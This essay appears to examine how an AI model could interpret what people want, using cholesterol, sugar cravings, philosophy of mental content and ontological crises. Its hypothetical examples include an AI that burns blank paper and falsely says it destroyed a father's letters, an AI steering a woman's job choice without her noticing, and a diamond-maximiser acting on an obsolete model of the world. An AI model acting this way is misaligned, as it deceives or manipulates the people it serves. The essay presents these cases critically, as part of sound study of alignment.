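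Applying the test also requires knowing what would happen if someone changed each variable. The pigeon's trainer can find this out by showing the pigeon more triangles. In 2006, HDL looked like a variable at the right level of detail because it was associated with healthy hearts, and researchers needed trials and genetic studies to learn that it wasn't.

### What the patient is asking for

An assistant that followed the surface reading would try to improve the number on the patient's next report. It would accept Diet A or Diet B, and it might prefer whichever drug looked best on the routine lab test. An assistant that followed the deep-cause reading would look for what makes high cholesterol dangerous, but its advice would be only as good as the causal model of the day. In 2006, it might have recommended torcetrapib if Pfizer had already been selling it. In 2026, it would aim at LDL or apoB.

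On the conception reading, what the patient wants depends largely on how she thinks of cholesterol. If she thinks of it as the stuff that clogs arteries, lowering LDL fits her request well. A drug that raised her total cholesterol would seem to her the opposite of what she asked for, and an assistant would have to explain the difference between LDL and HDL before claiming that the drug fitted her conception.

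These differences matter less than they seem to, because hardly anyone wants lower cholesterol for its own sake. The patient wants to avoid a heart attack and live longer, just as the thirsty traveller wanted to stop being thirsty. That is why Diet B would be a bad answer to her request if HDL protected her, even though it lowers everything "cholesterol" could refer to, and why torcetrapib was a failure even though it hit both of its targets. No theory of what "cholesterol" refers to would have revealed either mistake. A better-informed version of the patient would presumably choose the treatment with the best evidence that it prevents heart attacks and deaths, whatever it did to a particular cholesterol measurement.

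Aiming at her health also has dangers. "Health" covers far more than she asked about, and an assistant could use it to justify managing her weight, drinking and sleep. It might also decide that quitting smoking would help her more than any change in cholesterol, and drop her request. The assistant can tell her that quitting would help more, but she asked for help with cholesterol, and she may have decided to deal with one thing at a time.

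She can also check her total on the next blood test, but not a general claim that the AI is looking after her heart. If the AI changes the target to LDL or apoB, it should tell her, explain which trials support the change, and warn her if the total is likely to go up. She can then take the proposal to her doctor, who may know a reason it wouldn't suit her.

A few people do want the total itself lowered. The anacetrapib trial admitted only people whose total cholesterol was 155 mg/dL or less. If someone at 170 wanted to join, an assistant that improved her apoB without lowering her total would not have got her into the trial.

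## Sugar cravings: what causes a desire and what the desire is for

The cholesterol patient could explain her request by saying she wanted to avoid a heart attack. Someone who asks an AI for something sweet can usually say only that she feels like it. Physiologists can say more about the cause, part of which seems to be gut cells that respond to glucose. She has probably never heard of these cells, but an AI that knows about them might conclude that she wanted glucose in her gut all along.

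### Mice that preferred sugar they couldn't taste

de Araujo, Oliveira-Maia and colleagues (2008), in *Food reward in the absence of taste receptor signaling*, studied mice without a protein that taste cells need to detect sweetness. Scitizen's *Food Reward in the Absence of Taste Receptor Signaling* (2008) describes the procedure. In daily sessions of 30 minutes, the mice found sugar water on one side of the cage one day and plain water on the other side the next. They had no preference at first but came to drink more of the sugar water. When the researchers put plain water on both sides, the mice drank almost entirely on the side where the sugar had been.

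Other sweet-blind mice received sucralose, a calorie-free sweetener, and developed no preference for it. Sugar also raised dopamine, a chemical involved in reward, in the brains of sweet-blind mice, while sucralose didn't. De Araujo and colleagues concluded that the mice were responding to calories. Scientific American's *Why Calories Taste Delicious* points out that all the experiments deprived the mice of food and water, which may have affected the results.

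In *The Gut-Brain Axis Mediates Sugar Preference*, Tan, Sisti and colleagues (2020) studied mice that could eat and drink freely. They offered nine normal mice a choice between glucose and the sweetener acesulfame K, at strengths that mice find equally attractive. The mice drank from both bottles at first, but after 48 hours they drank almost nothing but glucose. Twelve mice that could not taste sweetness also switched to sugar. Signals about glucose travelled from the intestine along the vagus nerve to a group of neurons in the brainstem. When the researchers silenced those neurons in six mice, the mice still chose either sweet drink over water but never came to prefer sugar to the sweetener.

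Calories may not be the cause. Mice also came to prefer a modified glucose that their bodies couldn't use for energy, but they developed no preference for fructose, which does supply energy. However, *Sugar Metabolism Regulates Flavor Preferences and Portal Glucose Sensing* (2018) reports that when researchers infused both kinds of glucose into the stomachs of mice, they much preferred the flavours paired with ordinary glucose. Only ordinary glucose raised dopamine when it entered the vein from the gut to the liver. So the gut's sensors and the body's use of the sugar may both contribute. An AI that aimed at "the cause" of the preference would already have to choose between them.

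Tan and colleagues also created a preference without sugar. They altered brainstem neurons in eight mice so that the drug clozapine would activate those neurons. The mice could choose between cherry and grape drinks, one much sweeter than the other, and at first the less sweet drink made up 18% of what they drank. The researchers added clozapine to that drink, and after two days its share was 61%. In eight mice without the alteration, the share went from 19% to 21%.

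### What happens in people

Charles Zuker, who led this research, believes that people have essentially the same pathway, according to HHMI, an American medical research institute. His belief is based on experiments in mice, and *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?* (2026) cautions that such experiments don't establish that the same mechanisms determine what children choose to eat.

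Ribeiro, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) report the most relevant human experiment in *Postingestive reward acts through behavioral reinforcement and is conserved in obesity*. They added maltodextrin, a bland carbohydrate that the body breaks down into glucose, to yogurt of one flavour and a nearly calorie-free thickener to yogurt of another, after checking that people couldn't tell the two additives apart. Fifty-two healthy volunteers ate each yogurt at home on two days. Afterwards, their intake shifted towards the flavour that had come with maltodextrin, but they didn't rate it as any more pleasant. The shift appeared only in those who hadn't favoured that flavour initially. An AI would conclude that these people's desires had changed if it went by what they ate, but not if it went by what they said they enjoyed.

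*Sucrose reduction with maintained sweetness level lowers glycemic fluctuations and energy intake* (Gaider, Kimmeswenger and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 32 healthy men had two equally sweet drinks on separate days, one with 10% sugar and the other with 7% sugar and a flavouring called hesperetin. Two hours after the drink with less sugar, the men reported less desire for a sweet snack, and they then ate about 10% less at breakfast. If a craving for sweetness were simply a craving for glucose, the drink with more sugar should have satisfied it better. However, the hesperetin may have contributed to the result, since only one drink contained it.

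Brain scans don't settle the matter either. In *Brain and physiological responses to flavored waters with different sweeteners*, Smeets, Veit and colleagues (2026) gave 30 adults equally sweet drinks made with sugar or with one of four alternatives. Blood flow in the hypothalamus, which helps regulate appetite, didn't differ between the drinks. In a midbrain region involved in reward, it was about 8% lower half an hour after sugar than after plain water or two of the alternatives. This study and Gaider's both had co-authors from companies that sell flavourings or sweeteners. In another 2026 study, *A low-calorie rebaudioside D–glucose–sodium sweetener matches sucrose in palatability*, people rated a low-calorie mixture about as highly as sugar for liking and wanting.

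Someone who wants "something sweet" might want the taste, glucose in her gut, or energy. Her craving might also be for whatever such cravings helped her ancestors get. *Sugar-Sweetened Beverages and Childhood Obesity* (2026) describes the human liking for sweetness as an adaptation to a world where sweet foods reliably provided energy. If that history determines what the craving is for, a diet drink doesn't satisfy it, even if she enjoys the drink.

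### The frog and the fly

Some philosophers think this kind of history determines what a mental state is about. According to teleosemantics, a mental state's content depends on its biological function, which is roughly what that kind of state did to help an animal's ancestors survive and reproduce.

The standard example is a frog that snaps at small dark things moving past it. Most are flies, but the frog will also snap at a lead pellet. This seems to be a mistake, and teleosemantics explains it by saying that the state that triggers the snap has a function, which it failed to perform this time. But the state could mean "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing". All three fit the frog's evolutionary history, because they nearly always went together in ancestral ponds. If the state means "small dark moving thing", snapping at the pellet was not a mistake.

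Ruth Millikan argues in *Biosemantics* (1989) that the meaning of the frog's signal depends on the systems that use it. The signal means whatever had to be true for those systems to do their job on the occasions when snapping helped the frog's ancestors. The stomach needs food and gets nothing from darkness or movement, so the signal means that there is food.

Karen Neander looks instead at the system that produces the signal. Garson explains this view in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* using the toad, which has brain cells that become active when a worm passes. Neander holds that these cells represent a small elongated object moving in the direction of its length. The toad benefits from the worm's nutrition, but its visual system can respond only to shape and movement. By the same reasoning, the frog's signal would represent a "small dark moving thing".

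Fred Dretske was mainly concerned with which cause in a chain a signal is about. A fly causes a pattern on the frog's retina, which causes a signal, and the signal could be about either the fly or the pattern. Dretske conceded that there is no principled way to choose if an animal has only one way of detecting something. But suppose a kangaroo rat can detect a rattlesnake by sight or sound, and can also learn to recognise its smell. All these stimuli produce the same internal state, and the list of them can keep growing, so Dretske concludes that the state is about the snake. This doesn't settle whether the state represents the snake as a snake or as a danger. Nor does he give a reason to choose "fly" over "food" for the frog.

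Garson discusses an invented case from Peter Schulte that closely resembles the sugar case. An insect turns red whenever it eats potassium, and because toads need potassium, they have evolved to snap only at the red insects. Neander proposed that a signal is about the more distant of two causes when the nearer cause carries information about the distant one but not vice versa. Schulte points out that redness carries information about potassium, so her rule makes the toad's signal mean "potassium-rich", even though she wanted perception to be about visible features. He prefers the more immediate cause, the red speck. Garson replies that both sides agree that the signal is about the insect and differ only over which of its properties it represents, which this report calls a problem of width.

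Sweetness is to sugar roughly as redness is to potassium. None of these philosophers was writing about desserts, but their methods suggest different answers.

| Method | The frog's signal | The desire for something sweet |
|---|---|---|
| Millikan: what the user of the signal needs | Food | Nourishment, so a diet drink fails |
| Neander: what the detector responds to | A small dark moving thing | A sweet taste, so a diet drink succeeds |
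| Dretske: what several signs have in common | No answer if the frog has only one way of detecting flies | Sugar, which both tongue and gut detect |

Dretske's method fits the mice surprisingly well. They could detect sugar with the tongue and the gut, and could learn that a new flavour came with it. On this account, the mice that drank clozapine had mistaken a flavoured drink for sugar.

These methods mostly concern perception, whereas a desire is for something that hasn't happened yet. The philosopher David Papineau proposes that a desire is for the effect that it has the biological function of producing. A desire for sweets led our ancestors to eat fruit, which gave them energy, which helped them to survive and have children. If we choose the last effect in this chain, every desire is for descendants, and a couple who use contraception are frustrating the desire they are acting on. A defender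 of this proposal can choose an earlier effect that distinguishes the desire for sweets from other desires, but eating something sweet, absorbing sugar and gaining energy are all reasonable choices.

Another problem is that Robin, Ludwig's chance duplicate of an ordinary person, has no ancestors, so a theory based entirely on evolutionary history implies that she doesn't want anything, even when she asks for cake. Millikan accepts consequences of this kind. They may be tolerable in a theory of how representation arose in nature, but they would hardly justify an assistant ignoring Robin's request.

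A craving can also get its function from learning within one lifetime. Someone who has drunk only diet cola for 20 years may have a craving that sugar never reinforced. To find out what her craving is for, an AI would have to look at her own history rather than her species' evolution.

### From the cause of a craving to its object

There is a serious case that a craving is for whatever explains it. In the past choices available to the honey buyer's AI, taste and origin always went together. The mouse experiments, however, separate taste from sugar, and the mice choose sugar. Suppose a woman says she only wants a sweet taste, but she comes to favour ordinary cola whenever she has unlabelled glasses of ordinary and diet cola, and she complains that diet drinks never quite satisfy her. Sugar explains her behaviour better than sweetness does, and she may simply be wrong about what she wants.

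Bertrand Russell took a similar view in *The Analysis of Mind* (1921). He thought desire was a kind of restlessness and its object was whatever ends it. A person could therefore discover what she had wanted by seeing what ended her restlessness.

Ludwig Wittgenstein objected that if a man wants an apple, and someone punches him in the stomach so hard that he loses his appetite, then by Russell's test he wanted the punch. Similarly, an injection of an appetite-suppressing drug might end a craving for cake, but someone who asks for cake is not asking for the injection.

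The cause of a craving is no better a guide to what the craving is for. An advertisement can make someone want ice cream without making her want the advertisement. Clozapine made mice prefer a flavoured drink by activating certain neurons. An AI that mistook this activation for what the mice wanted would look for other ways to activate the neurons, much as the strawberry AI looked for ways to get the button pressed.

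The difference is easy to state formally. Let $h$ be the glucose that has followed sweet tastes in a person's past, and let $W(h)$ be the strength of her craving, which increases with $h$. Let $t$ be how sweet a snack tastes, and $g$ the glucose it would supply now. She might value snacks in either of these ways:

$$u_{\text{taste}} = W(h)\,t, \qquad u_{\text{glucose}} = W(h)\,g.$$

Past glucose explains the strength of the craving in both formulas. But under the first, she gains nothing from the glucose in the snack in front of her. The AI can't work out which formula is right from a study that shows how $h$ affects $W$. It can't work this out from her record with ordinary sweets either, because $t$ and $g$ rise together in them.

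Psychologists can test whether an animal acts to get a particular outcome. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson (1981) trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made some of them ill after they ate the pellets. When the lever was later tested without delivering any pellets, these rats pressed it less than the others did. So the rats had been pressing at least partly to get the pellets, not just out of habit. An AI can ask a person, "If this had no sugar in it, would you still want it?" Someone who says yes wants the taste, regardless of what trained her to want it.

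The physiology is still useful after she answers. She may be wrong about whether the sugar-free version will leave her satisfied, and the AI can warn her if it has good evidence that it won't. But that is a prediction about how she will feel afterwards, and she can accept it and still choose the diet drink.

### Lonnie and the glass of milk

The American philosopher Peter Railton describes a more important mistake in *Moral Realism* (1986). Lonnie is travelling abroad and feels miserable. He wants to settle his stomach and craves something familiar, a tall glass of milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated. Milk would be hard on his stomach and make him feel worse, while clear fluids would soon make him feel better.

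Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who is Lonnie with full information about his body, mind and circumstances, a vivid imagination and no faults of reasoning. We ask what Lonnie-Plus would want the actual Lonnie to seek, given the state Lonnie is in, rather than what he would want for himself, since he either isn't dehydrated or has already had some water. He would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids, and Railton takes this to show that drinking them is in Lonnie's interest. Ordinary facts about dehydration explain this answer, and they would hold even if nobody imagined Lonnie-Plus.

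People can sometimes discover their interests without understanding them. In Railton's story, Lonnie drinks the milk and feels worse. He then notices a sign for 7-Up, another familiar drink, and has a couple of bottles. His mood improves over the next few hours, so he buys more, and by the next morning he feels much better. He has started to want what was good for him without learning why. The sweet-blind mice learned through their guts to choose a nourishing drink in much the same way. But this process can also go wrong, as when the mice that drank clozapine learned to prefer a drink that did nothing for them, or when people learn to crave cigarettes.

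The example supports a modest kind of re-targeting. Lonnie craves milk, so Lonnie-Plus doesn't show that he secretly wanted clear fluids. But Lonnie also wants to settle his stomach, and he wrongly expects milk to do it. An AI can tell him that he is probably dehydrated, that milk may make him feel worse and that water would help, without claiming to have found the true meaning of his request.

### Can anyone speak for a fully informed self?

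David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), doubts that a fully informed self could compare all the lives a person might lead. She would need to know what each life is like to live, and she couldn't learn that from descriptions alone. But living some lives would prevent her from experiencing others as they really are. After sampling many sophisticated lives, for example, she couldn't find out what it is like to be an Amish woman who doesn't know what other lives are available. She could forget each life before starting the next, but she would then have to recover all the memories at once and judge between the lives, and it isn't clear why we should trust her judgement after that.

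Sobel also worries that the informed self might have too low an opinion of the actual person. The informed self might see ordinary life as we would see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that it wasn't worth living.

Connie Rosati raises a different problem in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). What people make of information depends on their personality, and enough information can change that personality. The fully informed self may therefore have concerns that the actual person neither shares nor respects, and it is unclear why the actual person should defer to that self's preferences merely because they share a past. Rosati still accepts some appeals to better conditions for choosing. She later argued that the actual person, when thinking calmly and clearly, must care about the results of choosing under those conditions.

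Lonnie's case avoids most of these difficulties. He needs to know only that he is dehydrated and what milk will do to his stomach, not what every possible life is like. Learning this won't change his personality. An AI can also give him the facts and see whether he changes his mind, so nobody has to guess whether he would accept the judgement of Lonnie-Plus. Sobel himself later defended asking what people would want if they were better informed, arguing that they would then have a more accurate idea of what they were choosing.

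The objections are much stronger when an AI tries to decide something larger. Suppose it concludes that a baker would give up baking and become a nurse if she were fully informed. It would have to know what both lives would be like for her, and whether she would still care about the same things once she knew all this. The AI's detailed knowledge of nutrition gives it no special authority on these questions.

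Even a small amount of information can distort a choice. Someone who pictured digestion vividly enough might lose her appetite for dinner, but this wouldn't show that dinner was bad for her. An AI could use true facts in this way to put people off things it thought they shouldn't want. It should give Lonnie the facts that are relevant to his stomach, not every unpleasant fact about dairy farming.

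### Serving a desire and serving an interest

Lonnie asked for milk, which may make him feel worse, while he would recover with water. An assistant can serve his desire by bringing milk or his interest by bringing water, but it shouldn't describe the water as a way of satisfying his craving for milk, because that would hide from him that it had overruled him. If it says plainly that it recommends water, he can answer that he knows about dehydration and wants milk anyway because it reminds him of home.

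The three readings lead to different results for different people.

| Who is asking | Deep-cause reading | Surface reading | Conception reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dieter who wants something sweet | Sugar, perhaps as a glucose tablet | Anything sweet, with or without sugar | A low-sugar dessert she likes |
| A person with diabetes whose blood sugar is too low | Glucose tablets | Possibly a diet drink | Glucose tablets or juice, if she knows why she needs them |
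| Lonnie | Clear fluids if the cause is dehydration, a reminder of home if it is homesickness | Anything that looks and tastes like milk | Milk |

The dieter would find it absurd to be offered a glucose tablet, even if gut sensors helped produce her craving. The conception reading gets Lonnie's desire right, but an assistant that acts on it will leave him feeling ill unless it also advises him.

The person with diabetes is in danger. Low blood sugar can make people confused, so she may ask for something sweet without being able to explain why, and a diet drink could delay the treatment she needs. The assistant should bring her ordinary fruit juice at once, without first working out whether she wants the taste or the glucose. The juice is sweet and raises her blood sugar, so it serves both her desire and her interest.

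## Heat, free will and ghosts: wants whose object the finer model lacks

Every request so far was about something real. The juice contained sugar, the lake on Twin Earth held a drinkable liquid, and even total cholesterol was a quantity a laboratory could measure. But people also want things that a more detailed model may not contain, such as a truly free choice, the approval of dead ancestors or safety for an immortal soul.

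An AI's model sometimes contains the thing a person wants, broken into smaller parts. At other times it contains only parts that do some of what the person expected the thing to do, or nothing that does any of it.

### Diamonds after nuclear physics

Yudkowsky's *Ontology identification problem*, on Arbital, describes the easiest case, an AI whose job is to make as much diamond as possible. The only problem is what counts as diamond, since there are no thieves or fakes to guard against, as there were with the diamond in the vault. The AI's programmers know chemistry but not nuclear physics, so its model treats atoms as basic objects, each with a type number and a list of the atoms it bonds to. Carbon is type 6, and the AI's goal is to maximize the number of type-6 objects bonded to exactly four other type-6 objects.

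Then the AI learns that atoms have parts. Its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no type-6 objects, so the goal as written no longer applies to anything. A person would immediately see how to fix the goal by defining a carbon atom as one whose nucleus has six protons. Yudkowsky knew of no general formula that would lead an AI to make the same fix.

Without the repair, an AI that can consider only universes built from atoms without parts might misinterpret experiments that reveal the nucleus. Its simplest explanation would be that an enormous computer, itself built from partless atoms, is simulating nuclear physics and sending the results to the AI's webcam. The AI would then ignore the carbon around it and try to increase the amount of diamond outside the simulation.

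An AI that understands nuclear physics but values only partless carbon would act in much the same way. Let $\varepsilon$ be the tiny probability it gives to partless carbon existing, $D(a)$ the amount of partless diamond it expects from action $a$ if so, and $k$ the fixed value it gives to every other universe. Then

$$EV(a) = \varepsilon\,D(a) + (1-\varepsilon)\,k.$$

Since $k$ is the same for every action, the AI picks the action with the highest $D(a)$, however small $\varepsilon$ is, so it plans entirely for a world that it thinks almost certainly doesn't exist.

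A critic replying to Arbital argued that the whole difficulty comes from writing the definition of diamond by hand. An AI that learned the word from experience can presumably update it by the same process as its physics improves. This is a good objection, especially now that AI systems learn most of their concepts from human writing, but it doesn't remove every difficulty. Carbon-14 has six protons and forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon, but it has two extra neutrons, and nobody who defined diamond before nuclear physics had decided whether it should count. Yudkowsky compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Once we think of a mind as a collection of abilities, we see that chimpanzees have some and lack others, and we have to decide how much those abilities matter to us.

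### Carrying a goal from one model to another

Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this predicament an ontological crisis and proposed a procedure for resolving simple ones. Each of his models has a finite set of hidden states. The agent's actions move the world between states with certain probabilities, and each state determines what the agent's sensors are likely to detect. If $U_0$ is the agent's utility over the old states, the procedure looks for $\phi(t \mid s)$, the probability that new state $s$ corresponds to old state $t$. The utility of a new state is then

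$$U_1(s) = \sum_t \phi(t \mid s)\, U_0(t).$$

The procedure chooses $\phi$ together with a map in the opposite direction, so that each model can be used to simulate the other as closely as possible. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back, it should get roughly what the new model predicts directly. Matching states should also produce similar sensor readings.

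De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. In the best of ten runs, the procedure matched each old end with the same end of the new corridor and split the new middle place almost equally between the two old inner places, so the agent still heads for the right-hand end. If it had wanted to stand one place to the left of that end, the same matching would give the new fourth place a utility of 1 and the middle place about 0.5, which also seems sensible.

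The procedure assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and possible actions, that a programmer has written its utility function over states that people understand, and that the two models resemble each other because both describe the same reality. De Blanc himself calls the method ad hoc and says that nobody could compute it for large models.

The procedure also has no way to show that something in the old model is missing from the new one. The probabilities in $\phi$ add up to 1 for every new state, so each new state has to correspond to some mixture of old ones. Suppose a man believes that when he visits his father's grave, his father is pleased and lets him sleep well. In the AI's model, the visits relieve the man's guilt, and the relief lets him sleep. The two models have the same structure, so the procedure could easily match the father's contentment with the man's relief. An AI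 that used this map would look for the quickest way to relieve the man's guilt, which might have nothing to do with his father.

### Warmth after the discovery of moving particles

In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, Yudkowsky proposes how people should respond to such discoveries. He imagines that people valued warmth in the outside world for its own sake, as we want our friends to be happy and not merely to seem happy. Scientists then discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Picturing colliding particles doesn't make anyone feel warm, so people might conclude that the universe contains no real heat and that their sensation of warmth is an illusion.

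Yudkowsky thinks they should conclude that the warm water was warm all along, and that its warmth consists of moving particles, just as a sock consists of threads. Our emotions respond to the mental pictures we were born with, so it isn't surprising that they don't respond to a picture from physics. His rule is that if X turns out to consist of Y, Y inherits the value of X by default, so a warm summer is still better than a cold winter.

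He says explicitly that this rule is normative, meaning it concerns how people should respond and doesn't predict how they will. In his view, someone who says there is no such thing as heat is usually making a normative claim too, that only heat without parts is worth caring about. Physics doesn't support either claim.

Yudkowsky also admits that discarding the value is consistent. Neither a person who has lost all feeling about warmth nor one who values moving particles as warmth wants to change. Someone still confused about heat could become either, and she can't decide between them just by trying to be consistent. Yudkowsky can only appeal to the intuitions she has now, and he suggests that it wouldn't be very sensible to end up valuing nothing at all.

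This appeal works well against someone who rejects everything that has parts, because nearly everything anyone loves has parts. It is much weaker against someone who gives up a single value, since a person who stopped caring about warmth, for example, would still care about her friends.

The rule also gives less guidance when one idea turns out to have covered two things. Suppose people had valued the heat of fires and the heat of chillies as a single kind of warmth. A chilli straight from the fridge still tastes hot, so moving particles can't explain both. People might go on valuing both kinds, or the discovery might change how they feel about chillies. Yudkowsky calls this a more complicated rescue and doesn't say how it should turn out. Both kinds of heat are real, though, as are LDL and HDL.

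When a desire rests on a false theory, a person should sometimes give up the theory and return to the feelings she had before she learned it. Scientists once thought that heat was a fluid called caloric. If someone believed that this fluid made warmth valuable, it would be silly for her to search for the closest thing to it, such as electricity. She can return to how she felt about warmth before she heard of caloric, and attach those feelings to moving particles. Yudkowsky recommends something similar to a person who thought that goodness was whatever God commands and then stopped believing in God. She could despair, or find the nearest thing to a god and obey that, but he expects her to find it more appealing to return to her earlier sense of right and wrong.

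Not everyone has earlier feelings to return to. Yudkowsky imagines aliens born with the sense that right actions are those their all-knowing Hive Queen commands. If they learn that she doesn't know everything, they might settle for a queen who knows a lot, or try to build a better one.

Another difficulty is that a false belief can lead people to a value worth keeping. Yudkowsky notes that Christian teaching about equal souls seems to have helped turn people against slavery. Someone who stopped believing in souls, and then gave up every conviction she had reached through that belief, might lose her belief in equal rights. Yudkowsky leaves open which of a person's moral theories an AI should preserve in such cases.

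### What would you have valued if you had always known?

Arbital's test for a good rescue is to ask what you would have come to value if you had grown up knowing the truth and nobody had ever suggested that you should panic about it.

The test works well for heat. Children learn at school that heat is the motion of particles, and they still enjoy warm baths. The test also rules out searching for a substitute fluid, such as electricity, since nobody who grew up with modern physics would think electricity is what makes warmth valuable.

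But the test depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that nobody suggests panic, which already removes some of the pressure to give up the value. The second is that you would have grown up with the same feelings. That is reasonable for warmth, because people are born liking it. But people mostly learn to care about the approval of ghosts from others who believe in them, so a child who had always known there were no ghosts might never have cared. If her family had taught her to honour the memory of the dead instead, she might have come to value that. An AI could therefore get almost any answer by choosing which childhood to imagine. Even if it chose fairly, Rosati's objection to fully informed selves would apply to the woman who grew up knowing there were no ghosts.

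The test may settle little in the case of free will. Suppose a woman asks her AI to leave her free to choose between two jobs, and the AI can already predict her choice from what it knows about her. Much of what she means by a free choice still exists in the AI's model. She weighs the reasons, her decision depends on how she weighs them, and nobody forces her. But if she also thinks a free choice has no prior causes, the AI may find nothing like that. It could offer to let radioactive decay determine which job she takes, which might break the chain of causes, but then she wouldn't be choosing.

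If she had always known that her choices had causes, she would probably still have wanted nobody to manipulate her. Whether she would have blamed wrongdoers as much is harder to guess, since people who accept the same physics disagree about blame. The AI can help her choose a job without knowing how she would have felt about blame, by describing both jobs fairly and not steering her. An AI that thought she wanted only to feel free could steer her towards either job, as long as she didn't notice.

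### Ghosts at the centre of a morality

In *The Pointers Problem*, the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski develops Wentworth's example of ghosts. He imagines people who give their ancestors' happiness a central place in their morality, and who talk about ghosts when they explain why they are honest and hardworking and why they don't murder family members. He makes ghosts this important to them because someone who merely wants ghosts to be happy may seem to have no problem if there are no ghosts, since no ghost is unhappy.

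Demski describes three ways such a person might react to learning that there are no ghosts. She might drop her ghost-based explanations and keep her other values as intact as possible, so that she still thinks lying is wrong. She might discard every value she had explained by ghosts, leaving things like physical pleasure, beauty and dancing. Or she might keep some of the values and drop others, perhaps by asking which she would have held anyway and which the belief in ghosts had distorted.

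An AI might be able to predict her reaction, but Demski argues this isn't enough. In his example, she wouldn't trust her own first reaction, and would want to think carefully about what a good reaction would be. If the AI acted on its prediction, it would treat her shock as her considered judgement.

Keeping everything else intact sounds like the best reaction partly because Demski's ghosts approve of honesty and disapprove of murder. If the ghosts also forbade widows to remarry, a person who kept all her other values would keep that rule too. The selective reaction avoids this, though it relies on something like Yudkowsky's test. A person can make it more reliable by considering her values one at a time. She can find plenty of reasons to be honest that have nothing to do with ghosts, and may find none for the rule about widows.

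Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, describes a Christian who reacts selectively to losing her faith. She still wants to help the poor, but she now bases this on decency or the common good instead of the Bible. He also mentions a much simpler problem, in which a man who has no sister gives an AI the goal of finding his sister. The AI should tell him that she doesn't exist rather than deliver the woman who most resembles a sister. He might then ask it to look for cousins.

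### People who never translate their values

Most people never redefine their desires in terms of a finer model of the world, according to Wei Dai in *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012). He imagines a robot that collects spare change around a house. Its goals refer to everyday objects, and when a prankster replaces its model of the world with particle physics, it crashes because it can't find those objects in the new model. Dai thinks people who learn physics avoid this because they keep their old categories and values, and add some rules for consulting physics when it is useful. A doctor, for example, can use chemistry to relieve a patient's pain without working out which patterns of particles are pain.

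Dai finds this clever but doubts it will always work. If people could run many copies of their minds on computers, or merge them, the everyday category of a person might no longer be enough to decide whose interests count. He also thinks nihilism deserves more consideration than it gets. Our categories evolved haphazardly, so there may be no principled way to translate the values that depend on them.

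He doubts, though, that losing faith in God is much of an ontological crisis. A world of gods, oneself, other people and ordinary matter stays much the same without the gods, whereas a world of particles contains none of these categories. Demski's example suggests that the similarity of the two worlds is the wrong measure of a crisis. Learning about atoms changes a person's whole picture of matter, yet, as one reader told Dai, it doesn't make it any harder to eat an apple. A person who stops believing in the ghosts loses only one category, but she may also lose her reasons for much of what she does. Another reader said that it is much harder to learn that something isn't real than that it isn't fundamental.

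Like people, an AI can pursue a goal framed in someone else's categories while using its own finer model to choose the means. Demski illustrates this with depression, which people treat as a single condition but many psychologists regard as a set of problems that reinforce one another. An AI whose model contained only the separate problems shouldn't try to convince a person that her depression had gone, and shouldn't limit itself to her simpler model either. He suggests it use a model that she would expect to track depression well, since she might trust an outstanding psychiatrist's judgement of her condition more than her own. This standard is sensible for depression but less useful for ghosts, because a believer may be convinced that a medium tracks them best.

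### A father's letters

Suppose a woman asks an AI to help her honour her dead father's wishes so that he can rest. He asked her to burn a box of letters unread, and she believes she must do it at his grave. The AI's model includes the letters, the grave, her promise and her grief, but no father who could rest.

The case for replacing the object is that it worked for carbon and heat, and that people shouldn't lose everything they attached to a false belief. But there are at least two possible replacements. One is the woman's peace of mind. An AI that aimed at this could save the letters for the family, burn a box of blank paper and tell her it had done as she asked. That would repeat the strawberry AI's mistake, because she asked for something for her father, not for a feeling. The other replacement is what her father wanted while he was alive. His wish was real, and the AI can respect it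 even if nobody ever checks.

If the AI keeps her conception, it helps her burn the letters at the grave. It can't satisfy the whole desire, because nothing in its model counts as her father being at rest, and it shouldn't tell her that he is. But it can help with everything she thinks she has to do, without trying to change her beliefs about death. This approach becomes dangerous if a medium tells her that her father needs ten more ceremonies at £500 each. An AI that acted only on her conception would keep paying, much as the diamond AI kept planning for partless carbon.

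Dropping the value would protect her from the medium and spare the AI from acting on a belief it considers false. But the AI shouldn't discard her value just because it could consistently do without it. She may also want to keep her word to her father whatever happens to the dead, and an AI that dropped the whole request would ignore that.

| What the AI does with the object | What it does for the woman | What could go wrong |
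|---|---|---|
| Replaces it with her peace of mind | Whatever comforts her | It may deceive her about the letters |
| Replaces it with her father's wish while alive | Burns the letters unread, wherever is convenient | She thinks that he still can't rest |
| Keeps her conception | Helps her burn them unread at the grave | It may pay for endless ceremonies |
| Drops the value | Tells her that nobody is waiting to rest and suggests keeping the letters | She breaks a promise that matters to her |

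Burning the letters unread at the grave takes little effort, carries out her father's wish, fits her own beliefs and will probably comfort her. Like the ordinary jar of honey, it is good on nearly every account, so the AI can help her do it without first arguing about the afterlife.

A more expensive wish would be harder. Suppose her father also asked her never to sell the family house, and she can no longer afford to keep it. Her decision may now depend partly on whether a sale could disturb him. If she asks, the AI should say that it doesn't think the dead can be disturbed, but that it can't prove it. It can also ask her why he wanted the house kept. If he wanted her brother always to have somewhere to live, she may decide that she can sell the house and still keep her promise by using some of the money to find her brother a flat.

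## Whale oil on trial: expert categories against common ones

The woman with her father's letters can't ask him why he wanted the house kept, and judges are often in a similar position. They have to decide what a word in a law covers, even though the legislators who wrote the law may be dead or may have disagreed with one another. This is especially awkward when experts group things differently from everyone else, as a New York court found in 1818 when it had to decide whether whale oil was fish oil.

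### Maurice v. Judd

New York had recently passed a law to protect the public from contaminated oil. It required inspectors to gauge, inspect and brand all fish oil sold there, and anyone who failed to comply could owe $25 a barrel, according to *Maurice v. Judd, 1818*, from the Historical Society of the New York Courts. Samuel Judd, an oil merchant, bought three uninspected barrels. When James Maurice, an inspector, sued him for the penalty, Judd replied that the barrels held whale oil and that a whale isn't a fish.

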